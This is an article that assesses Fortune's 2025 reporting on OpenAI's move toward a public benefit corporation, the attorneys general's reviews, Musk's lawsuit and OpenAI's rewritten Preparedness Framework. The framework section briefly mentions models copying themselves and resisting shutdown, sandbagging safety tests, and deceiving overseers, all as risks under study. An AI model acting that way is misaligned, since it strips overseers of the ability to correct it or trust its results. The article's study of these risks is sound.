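# Fortune magazine's 2025 reporting on OpenAI's restructuring and safety disputes

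## OpenAI at the start of 2025 and the Fortune journalists who covered it

Fortune is an American business magazine with a daily news site. In 2025 it followed a series of disputes at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI was trying to free its business from the charity that controlled it. It also rewrote its rules for testing dangerous models, and its lawyers sent demands for documents to some of its critics. Fortune's own reporters obtained some of the material in its articles, and some came from other outlets or news agencies.

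### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission, as later worded, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Donations funded the laboratory until its leaders concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donors would pay for.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the new arm. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did had no vote where investors'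 interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman came back, and several of the directors who had removed him stepped down. The nonprofit formally kept its control, but that control looked much weaker in practice.

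A year later the arrangement was also making it harder to raise money. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, whose value independent advisers would set, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that investors providing capital on this scale wanted "conventional equity", and that the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

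The text did not make entirely clear how much control the nonprofit would lose. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers California, noted that OpenAI had stopped short of saying that control would pass to the for-profit company. But Fortune reporter Kali Hays (2024) wrote in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the nonprofit would survive without a controlling role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms Hays's reading, describing the original proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 and went ahead with a revised deal, the recapitalization, in October.

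### Why two attorneys general had a say

Delaware had a claim to oversight because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. Under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice took to be "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms of any deal before it closed, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that in any restructuring the nonprofit would get full value for its stake.

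Axios also noted that Delaware has a reputation for regulating nonprofits lightly, so it was unclear at the time whether the letter would lead to much. But Jennings went on to disclose her investigation in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought to stop the conversion. She did so in an amicus brief, an argument submitted to the court by someone who is not a party to the case. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) covered the filing on 2 January.

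California became involved because OpenAI has its headquarters there. *Government Code section 12598*, reproduced by Public.Law, gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, with broad powers to bring enforcement actions. On 6 December 2024, a deputy to Attorney General Rob Bonta asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. According to CalMatters, the deputy cited OpenAI's own articles of incorporation, under which those assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to a charitable purpose.

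The restructuring also raised the question of how much the nonprofit would be owed if it gave up control of the business. Critics had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion.

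Fortune wrote in April 2025 that the plan required Bonta's approval. That is reasonable shorthand, but section 12598 provides for supervision and lawsuits, and Jennings eventually issued a statement that she did not object. The attorneys general mattered because they could sue OpenAI, and few investors would want to close a deal under that threat.

### The reporters and their newsletter

Sharon Goldman's byline appears most often in Fortune's coverage of these disputes. She was an AI reporter who came from the technology site VentureBeat, according to Fortune's *Sharon Goldman* page. Roush (2026), in *Fortune’s Goldman departing to start new venture*, reported her departure on 10 June 2026, and her Fortune articles now carry the label "Former AI Reporter". Her new venture is Ground Level AI, a newsletter and podcast.

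Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, runs the magazine's AI coverage and sometimes shares a byline with his reporters. He spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining Fortune in 2019, and Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* page also lists his book, *Mastering AI*. Alexei Oreskovic, the tech editor, works from San Francisco and has covered the tech industry for more than two decades, including a period at Reuters, according to Fortune's *Alexei Oreskovic* page.

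Beatrice Nolan covered the story from London. Fortune's *Beatrice Nolan* page listed her as a tech reporter on the AI team in late 2025, and she is now a senior AI reporter. She was covering the restructuring by February 2025, when she wrote about OpenAI's idea of giving its nonprofit board new powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

Kahn is the lead author of *Eye on AI*, which Fortune calls its flagship AI newsletter. Goldman was a co-author, and Nolan is one now. On the newsletter's page, Fortune describes it as a guide to how AI is changing business, from the companies that build the technology to the large corporations that buy it, with some attention to the wider economy and society. The description does not mention safety, though Kahn and Goldman had both broken stories about safety before 2025.

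### What Fortune had already reported in 2024

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published on 21 May 2024, reported that OpenAI had never kept a public promise to its superalignment team. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to that, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. By the time the article appeared, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

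The headline omits one source's caveat that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, and that most of it could in principle have come in the fourth year. If so, a small allocation in the first ten months did not break the pledge, but dissolving the team made it impossible to keep. Later reporting supports the core of the story. In April 2026, the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew, though some of the New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Kahn.

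Goldman's main article that year, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), has a narrower base. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated in an interview with Goldman that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only 16 or so remained. Goldman named eight of those who had left, which gives the claim some independent support. The total is still the estimate of one man who had left OpenAI four months earlier, and the headline properly attributes it to him. The article also includes the views of prominent researchers, among them Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who think the fear of AGI is overblown. The day after publication, Fortune added a statement in which OpenAI defended its safety record, but left in the original line that the company had not responded.

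In October, Fortune (2024) repeated the estimate as settled fact, writing that about half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left by the end of the summer. It did not attribute the count to Kokotajlo, and it widened the group from researchers on the long-term risks of AGI to safety staff in general. The article also cited an earlier Fortune report, based on unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test the GPT-4o model for safety before its launch.

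The most direct forerunner of the 2025 coverage was Hays's report of 13 September 2024, *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024). Two people familiar with a company-wide meeting told her that Altman had said OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably the following year. Hays made clear that rumours of a restructuring had circulated for months and that the news was Altman's telling the staff. Other outlets repeated the story and credited it, including Engadget in *OpenAI is reportedly moving away from its complicated non-profit structure next year*. Reuters reported later in September that control would pass to a PBC. OpenAI's December plan confirmed Hays's account of the company's intentions, although the nonprofit ultimately kept control.

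### Staff stories, newsletters, wire stories and commentary

Only some of the articles on Fortune's site are its own reporting. Fortune's journalists write the staff stories and also the newsletters, which carry a separate label and leave more room for opinion. Wire stories are Associated Press or Bloomberg articles that Fortune republishes under the agency's byline, and commentary comes from outside contributors.

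Just after midday on December 27, 2024, Fortune posted a Bloomberg reporter's article about OpenAI's plan. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business* (Ghaffary, 2024) described a change that OpenAI was considering. Three hours later, Fortune posted a staff story by Hays, who treated the same announcement as confirmation of what she had reported in September. The two pages share a design and the Fortune logo, and only the word "Bloomberg" after Ghaffary's name reliably distinguishes the outside article from the staff one. Fortune's coverage of the May 2025 reversal also began with an outside report, followed by staff coverage. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) wrote *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* for the Associated Press, and the next day Oreskovic and a colleague, Verne Kopytoff, each discussed the news in a newsletter, as Fortune's *OpenAI*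 archive for May shows.

That archive lists everything Fortune has tagged "OpenAI", 15 items to a page. Two of its pages, as of June 2026, give an idea of the mix.

| Kind of item | 10–23 April 2025 | 3–11 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stories | 7 | 8 |
| Newsletters | 7 | 4 |
| Wire stories | 0 | 3 |
| Outside commentary | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Four items on the April page of Fortune's *OpenAI* archive concern the restructuring or safety. Goldman wrote all four, including one with Kahn about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's document on testing models for severe risks. The other three cover protests by former employees and the advisers OpenAI chose for its nonprofit. The last of these is a newsletter, which leaves three staff stories on the disputes in two weeks.

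The November page of Fortune's *OpenAI* archive has three stories about the safety of OpenAI's own products. Two are from the Associated Press, one on an accusation that the company rushed an unsafe product to market and the other on an allegation that ChatGPT told a 17-year-old how to die. Nolan wrote the third, about OpenAI's new safety tools. She also wrote a piece that week on the weaknesses of "reasoning" models in general. Counting that piece, there are two staff stories and two agency stories.

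The tag is a poor guide to how much Fortune wrote about OpenAI. Five of the seven April newsletters have headlines about Instagram, Meta, tariffs or Apple, presumably because they mention OpenAI further down. The November page includes a story about an "open AI platform" for tracking changes to the planet, apparently because of the similar name. Two pages are too few to estimate a proportion for the year, but they show why every byline needs checking. In October, for instance, Goldman's story on OpenAI's subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) appears in Fortune's *OpenAI* archive within a few entries of an Associated Press report on California's new chatbot law and a Bloomberg report on OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom.

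### Fortune's business ties to AI companies

Fortune also runs conferences where executives it covers speak. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, spoke at its Brainstorm AI event in San Francisco in December 2025. Nolan wrote a staff story about his remarks that Fortune's *OpenAI* archive lists under 9 December. The Eye on AI page has a sponsor slot.

Fortune's clearest commercial agreement with an AI company is with Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with OpenAI. In July 2024 Fortune was among the first publishers to join Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme (Albergotti, 2024, *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers*). Perplexity pays publishers part of the advertising revenue when their articles appear beside its ads, but would say only that their share is a double-digit percentage. Publishers also get a year's free use of Perplexity's business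 product for their staff (Press Gazette, 2024). There is no evidence that the conference or the Perplexity agreement affected what Fortune published about OpenAI. None of the 2024 exclusives by Kahn, Goldman and Hays carries a notice that AI helped to draft it.

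## The restructuring, from the April protests to the October deal

Opposition to OpenAI's plan intensified in April 2025, while the two attorneys general were reviewing it. Sharon Goldman wrote three articles about the dispute in less than two weeks.

### A court brief, four advisers and an open letter

On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable mission he had helped establish, and the former employees agreed. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them.

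*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) gave most space to a declaration by one of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had since become a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees promise never to disparage the company. Markov had also come to see OpenAI's charter, its published commitments on AGI, as "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic recruits. OpenAI did not comment directly on his claims about Altman.

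The brief was a public court document. Goldman added a message from Markov, who told her that he would lose "a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. That makes it harder to dismiss him as a biased employee of a rival. But the article does not mention whether he also held shares in Anthropic, which might have gained from OpenAI's troubles.

About three weeks later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief. In a footnote to a ruling on which of Musk's claims could go ahead, she wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She made no finding on whether Markov was right about Altman. She had accepted earlier briefs from Delaware's attorney general and the advocacy group Encode.

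Goldman's (2025) next piece, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, was a 17 April newsletter about a commission that would advise OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) had named the four advisers two days earlier, and Reuters reported the names the same day. Goldman thought that such well-known people, among them the labour leader Dolores Huerta and the Apple director Monica Lozano, could help convince California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI still took its charitable mission seriously. A coalition of nonprofits and labour groups had petitioned Bonta a week earlier to stop the conversion.

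The timing is weaker evidence than the newsletter suggests. OpenAI (2025) had announced the commission on 2 April, a week before the petition, so the petition cannot have prompted it. OpenAI may still have chosen the members with Bonta in mind, because his office had been asking questions since December. Goldman's comparison of the nonprofit's old and new jobs was better supported. The nonprofit had existed to see that AGI was developed safely, and now it seemed likely to help other charities use OpenAI's products. She also mistakenly called the planned PBC a "B Corp", which is a private certification.

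The third article, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), appeared on 23 April. More than 30 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees, had signed a letter asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to halt the restructuring. Five of the former employees had also signed the brief. The signatories published the letter on a website, Not For Private Gain.

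The newsletter Obsolete has a better claim to this story than Fortune, because it obtained the 25-page letter before its release. *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* identified the main authors, whom Goldman did not name: Page Hedley, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The newsletter's writer disclosed past or present ties to organisations connected with two of them.

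Obsolete also explained the argument more fully. The coalition that had petitioned Bonta wanted the nonprofit to receive a fair price for what it gave up, but the letter's signatories argued that no price could be fair, because money for other good causes would not make up for losing control of the company that might build AGI. They wanted the attorneys general to step in and, if necessary, remove directors.

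OpenAI did not answer Obsolete, but it sent Goldman a statement saying that the new company would be a PBC like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". OpenAI had used almost the same words about the court brief twelve days earlier, when they were true of at least Markov. But Markov had not signed the letter, and after publication the group behind it pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed worked at Anthropic. Fortune added the correction below OpenAI's statement in the article.

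### The reversal in May

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Altman credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC.

Fortune first ran the Associated Press story, at 4:26 pm New York time. O'Brien and Beaty reported that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own board members at first. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, would not tell reporters how large a stake the nonprofit would get. OpenAI would remove the limit on profits. Altman conceded that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but said that the new structure was good enough for investors.

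Four and a half hours later, Fortune's tech editor published an analysis, *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*. Oreskovic (2025) argued that OpenAI had a charitable mission and a product meant to make money, and that the original plan was meant to separate the two. Keeping them together "simply pushes the problem out of sight", he wrote, until the next crisis. He asked whether the nonprofit could meaningfully control the company's daily business, and whether its new advisers could veto OpenAI's plans. He also asked whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's stake until it lost control, since Altman expected AGI to cost trillions of dollars and the investors who provided that money would want shares.

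Part of the answer was already in the Associated Press story, which Oreskovic did not mention: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, which gives it at least one lasting source of power. OpenAI had also addressed the question about the advisers by describing their role as informing its philanthropy. Oreskovic left out the end of the profit cap too, although it would have strengthened his argument, because without the cap investors had more to gain from putting profit ahead of the mission.

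The next day Fortune sent out nearly the same text as a newsletter, *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions* (Oreskovic, 2025). It added a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was still negotiating its place in the new arrangement, and a statement from Musk's lawyer dismissing the reversal. Neither article contained substantial new reporting, but both were valuable because they treated the announcement with suspicion when it was easy to take it as a victory for OpenAI's critics.

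Later in May, Obsolete obtained a letter that OpenAI's lawyers had sent to Bonta. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* revealed that the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors as well as appoint them. It also explained that the for-profit arm's existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, whereas PBC directors have to balance the two. This legal change supports Oreskovic's main point better than anything in his own article, and the threat of dismissal does not alter the directors' duty while they are in office. The finance chief of SoftBank, a Japanese company investing tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, told analysts that from its perspective "nothing has really changed".

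### The October deal

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced the completed recapitalization on 28 October. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, set out the terms between the two companies:

- Microsoft would own 27% of the new PBC, a stake worth about $135 billion.
- It would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify that they had.
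- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.
- It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its Azure cloud services.

These terms came from the announcement. Nolan also wrote that Bonta "told Fortune in a statement" that he would not go to court to oppose the deal, having secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) has nearly the same wording, though Nolan's phrasing suggests an exclusive comment. Bonta's office posted the statement at 10:26 am New York time, almost two hours before the time on Nolan's article.

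The article is accurate and clear about Microsoft, but it has much less on the charity. Nolan reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company. She did not report the size of its stake, about 26%, or that Microsoft now owned slightly more. The charity's stake was worth some $130 billion at the valuation implied by Microsoft's share, roughly $500 billion. Nolan also quoted none of the people who had spent the year opposing the restructuring.

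The other gap is the safety conditions, which Bonta's statement only hinted at. The Delaware Department of Justice published its terms the same day. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety and security committee stays with the nonprofit and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own release standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board. Delaware thus dealt with part of the problem described in Obsolete's May article, but the directors still have to balance the mission against profit on other questions.

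California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, the memorandum required the foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources. The foundation also had a year to add another director who did not sit on the PBC's board.

### How the May questions turned out

The advisory commission recommended in July 2025 that a nonprofit continue to control OpenAI, but its recommendations were not binding, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

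The foundation's special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shares, largely answers Oreskovic's worry about dilution. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar explained that this stock gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. It also gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles of incorporation do not define. New investors can therefore reduce the foundation's percentage without taking away its power to choose directors, and the foundation would keep that power even if it sold its whole 26%.

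Fortune published that explanation in July 2026 as outside commentary. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that had pressed Bonta to intervene. They wrote the piece to urge the Securities and Exchange Commission to demand fuller disclosure before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Their description of the stock is specific enough to check against the company's articles. They also reported, citing a reply to a public records request, that Bonta's office was still investigating OpenAI.

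It is harder to say whether the foundation can control the company's daily business, because the two boards have almost the same members. By autumn 2026 the foundation had 11 directors, and the *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two who were not also on the PBC's board: Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before California's deadline. Two finance executives joined both boards in July.

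The overlap matters most when the company's interests and the charity's diverge. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that OpenAI's leaders held personal stakes in companies that did business with it, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In one case, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Committed opponents wrote the review and regard the structure itself as a conflict of interest, but the count of directors does not depend on their opinion. The review also cites a February 2026 Fortune article reporting that OpenAI had dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement.

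OpenAI has defended the arrangement mainly by pointing to the foundation's wealth. In January 2026 the company called the foundation "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Taylor had argued in October that the foundation's stake would grow with the company and pay for more charitable work. Both points may well be right, but Oreskovic and the April signatories were asking about control. The foundation has strong formal powers, but most of the people who would have to use them against the company also sit on the company's board.

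### Musk's lawsuit

Oreskovic had also wondered whether Musk would drop his case after the May reversal. He did not. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI to proceed with its own claims that Musk had waged a long campaign of harassment against it, including a "sham bid" for its assets, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. The bid was Musk's $97.4 billion offer earlier that year, which Altman had rejected.

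Musk's case shrank before it reached a jury. He had started with 26 claims, and four remained against OpenAI and its co-defendants that April, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 25 April only two were left for trial, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. The judge had earlier dismissed the claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. Bonta's office had also refused to let him sue in California's name, noting his interest in his own AI company, xAI. He therefore had to argue largely from his own history as a donor.

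The size of Musk's donations was therefore important, and Fortune had it wrong. Both versions of Oreskovic's analysis put his early contribution at $100 million. The figure in the court case was $38 million, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the same amount. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026) described whether those donations had created a charitable trust as one of the core legal questions. Oreskovic also wrote that Musk had "invested" the money, a common but misleading way to describe gifts to a charity. Both versions of the analysis still had the $100 million figure, uncorrected, in spring 2026.

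The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune (2026), drawing on other outlets including CNBC and Reuters, noted near the top of its account that the jury had not ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises as a nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jurors also had not decided whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. The verdict removed a threat to the recapitalization but did not settle the question that the former employees had tried to raise in April 2025.

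Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit expired was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. As of early December 2026, no decision on an appeal had been reported.

A separate part of Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law, may continue. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July 2026 he won an order that could lead to the court considering those claims. Gonzalez Rogers had already expressed doubts about them, remarking after the May trial that there was "a lot of competition" in the AI industry (Swift, 2026).

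## The rewritten safety framework and other safety disputes

In April 2025 Goldman also covered a dispute that had little to do with the restructuring. On 15 April, four days after the former employees went to court, OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework, the document on testing models for severe risks. OpenAI (2025) had announced in February that it was working on a revision.

### What OpenAI changed

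OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would score each model from "low" to "critical" on each risk, both without and with safeguards.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI will track a capability only if the harm is also plausible, measurable, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met these criteria. It dropped persuasion, which it decided did not meet them.

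OpenAI made five other capabilities "research categories", which it would study without yet setting thresholds. They include autonomous replication, where a model copies itself and resists shutdown, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is an odd explanation because "medium" had been the limit for release.

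| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below with safeguards in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
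| At the critical level | No further development unless safeguards bring the score down to "high" | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a dangerous system | No provision | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions |
| Team responsible for the testing | A dedicated Preparedness team | No team named |

### Fortune's story and its sources

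Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the removal of persuasion and reported that the changes had divided experts. The news came from a public announcement, so their own contribution was mostly the reaction. Five critics sent them comments or statements:

- Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris".
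- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.
- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, warned of a race to the bottom.
- Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone".
- Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but worried that companies would stop giving priority to risks just as their models approached them.

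Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, describing a shift from treating persuasion as a core risk to handling it through usage rules or regulation. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to speak.

Goldman and Kahn also quoted a post on X by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler was glad to see the framework updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Goldman and Kahn reported the complaint without comparing the framework's two versions, which largely support it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test copies of a model that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 version mentions fine-tuning as a test method only as an example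 of what OpenAI might do before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. "Quietly" is also fair, because OpenAI's list of changes omits this one.

Fortune quoted nobody from OpenAI and did not mention asking the company for comment. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, published the day before, included an interview with Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company. She said the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Axios also reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, which would have strengthened Bogen's point, but it did not mention the clause about rivals or the fine-tuning tests. Its article is the better short guide to what OpenAI intended, though Fortune's explains the objections better.

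### The argument over persuasion

The anonymous researcher gave the best defence of dropping persuasion. He told Fortune that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn illustrated the ambivalence with a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A model that did this and one that spread the theories would get the same high score on a test of persuasive power. A propaganda campaign also needs accounts and an audience, and OpenAI can look for those only once people are using the model.

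OpenAI's own 2023 definitions provide the best argument against the change. A "high" score meant a model was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and a "critical" score meant it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Monitoring would detect a campaign by such a model only after it had started, perhaps too late to protect an election. Radsch added that persuasion can be dangerous to individuals, such as children, whatever its effect on society.

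Persuasion is hard to measure, which is a good reason not to set a threshold for it. But the critics have the stronger case on its omission from the research categories. OpenAI created those categories partly for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously, and it put nuclear weapons there. Its argument that persuasion often needs "solutions at a systemic or societal level" does not explain why it left persuasion off the research list as well.

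Etzioni's complaint that OpenAI was "downgrading deception" is only partly right. The 2023 framework included deception tests in its persuasion category. In 2025 OpenAI made a model's deception of its overseers part of a research category called "undermining safeguards", but dropped deception of the public from the framework.

New legal requirements in California and the European Union have since led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets those requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it doesn't restore what OpenAI dropped in 2025. It sets out no levels of manipulation risk, and OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

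### Three sentences in the Fortune story

Fortune's headline said that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". That is a reasonable summary if "critical" has its ordinary meaning, but "critical" was also the top level of OpenAI's scale, and Axios reported that the company's recent models had only reached "medium" on persuasion. OpenAI had removed the whole persuasion category. The article's opening sentence is more precise and says that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

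Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". This is correct if risk is measured after safeguards. But they contrasted it with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models if it took suitable precautions, which made the change look bigger than it was. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could already release a model that scored "high" before safeguards, as long as safeguards brought it down to "medium". Those safeguards could include limiting access to trusted users.

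The more important change is how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, but in 2025 it called that method flawed and said it would assess each safeguard instead. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends whether the safeguards suffice, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The criticism of the old method is reasonable, since a model that refuses to help in a test may still help a determined user. But the new standard is harder for outsiders to check. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure but objected that OpenAI does not specify how certain it has to be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

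The third sentence is the least accurate. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause about rivals, which does cover critical models, concerns how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be. OpenAI could release a critical model whenever it judged the safeguards sufficient, whether or not a rival had gone first. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justified the release by describing the model's safeguards.

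Fortune also quoted the clause without its conditions, which readers needed to weigh the warnings from Tegmark and Marcus. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the next sentence commits the company to meeting four conditions before it relaxes its requirements. It must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do not remove the worry, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

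### Other disputes in 2025

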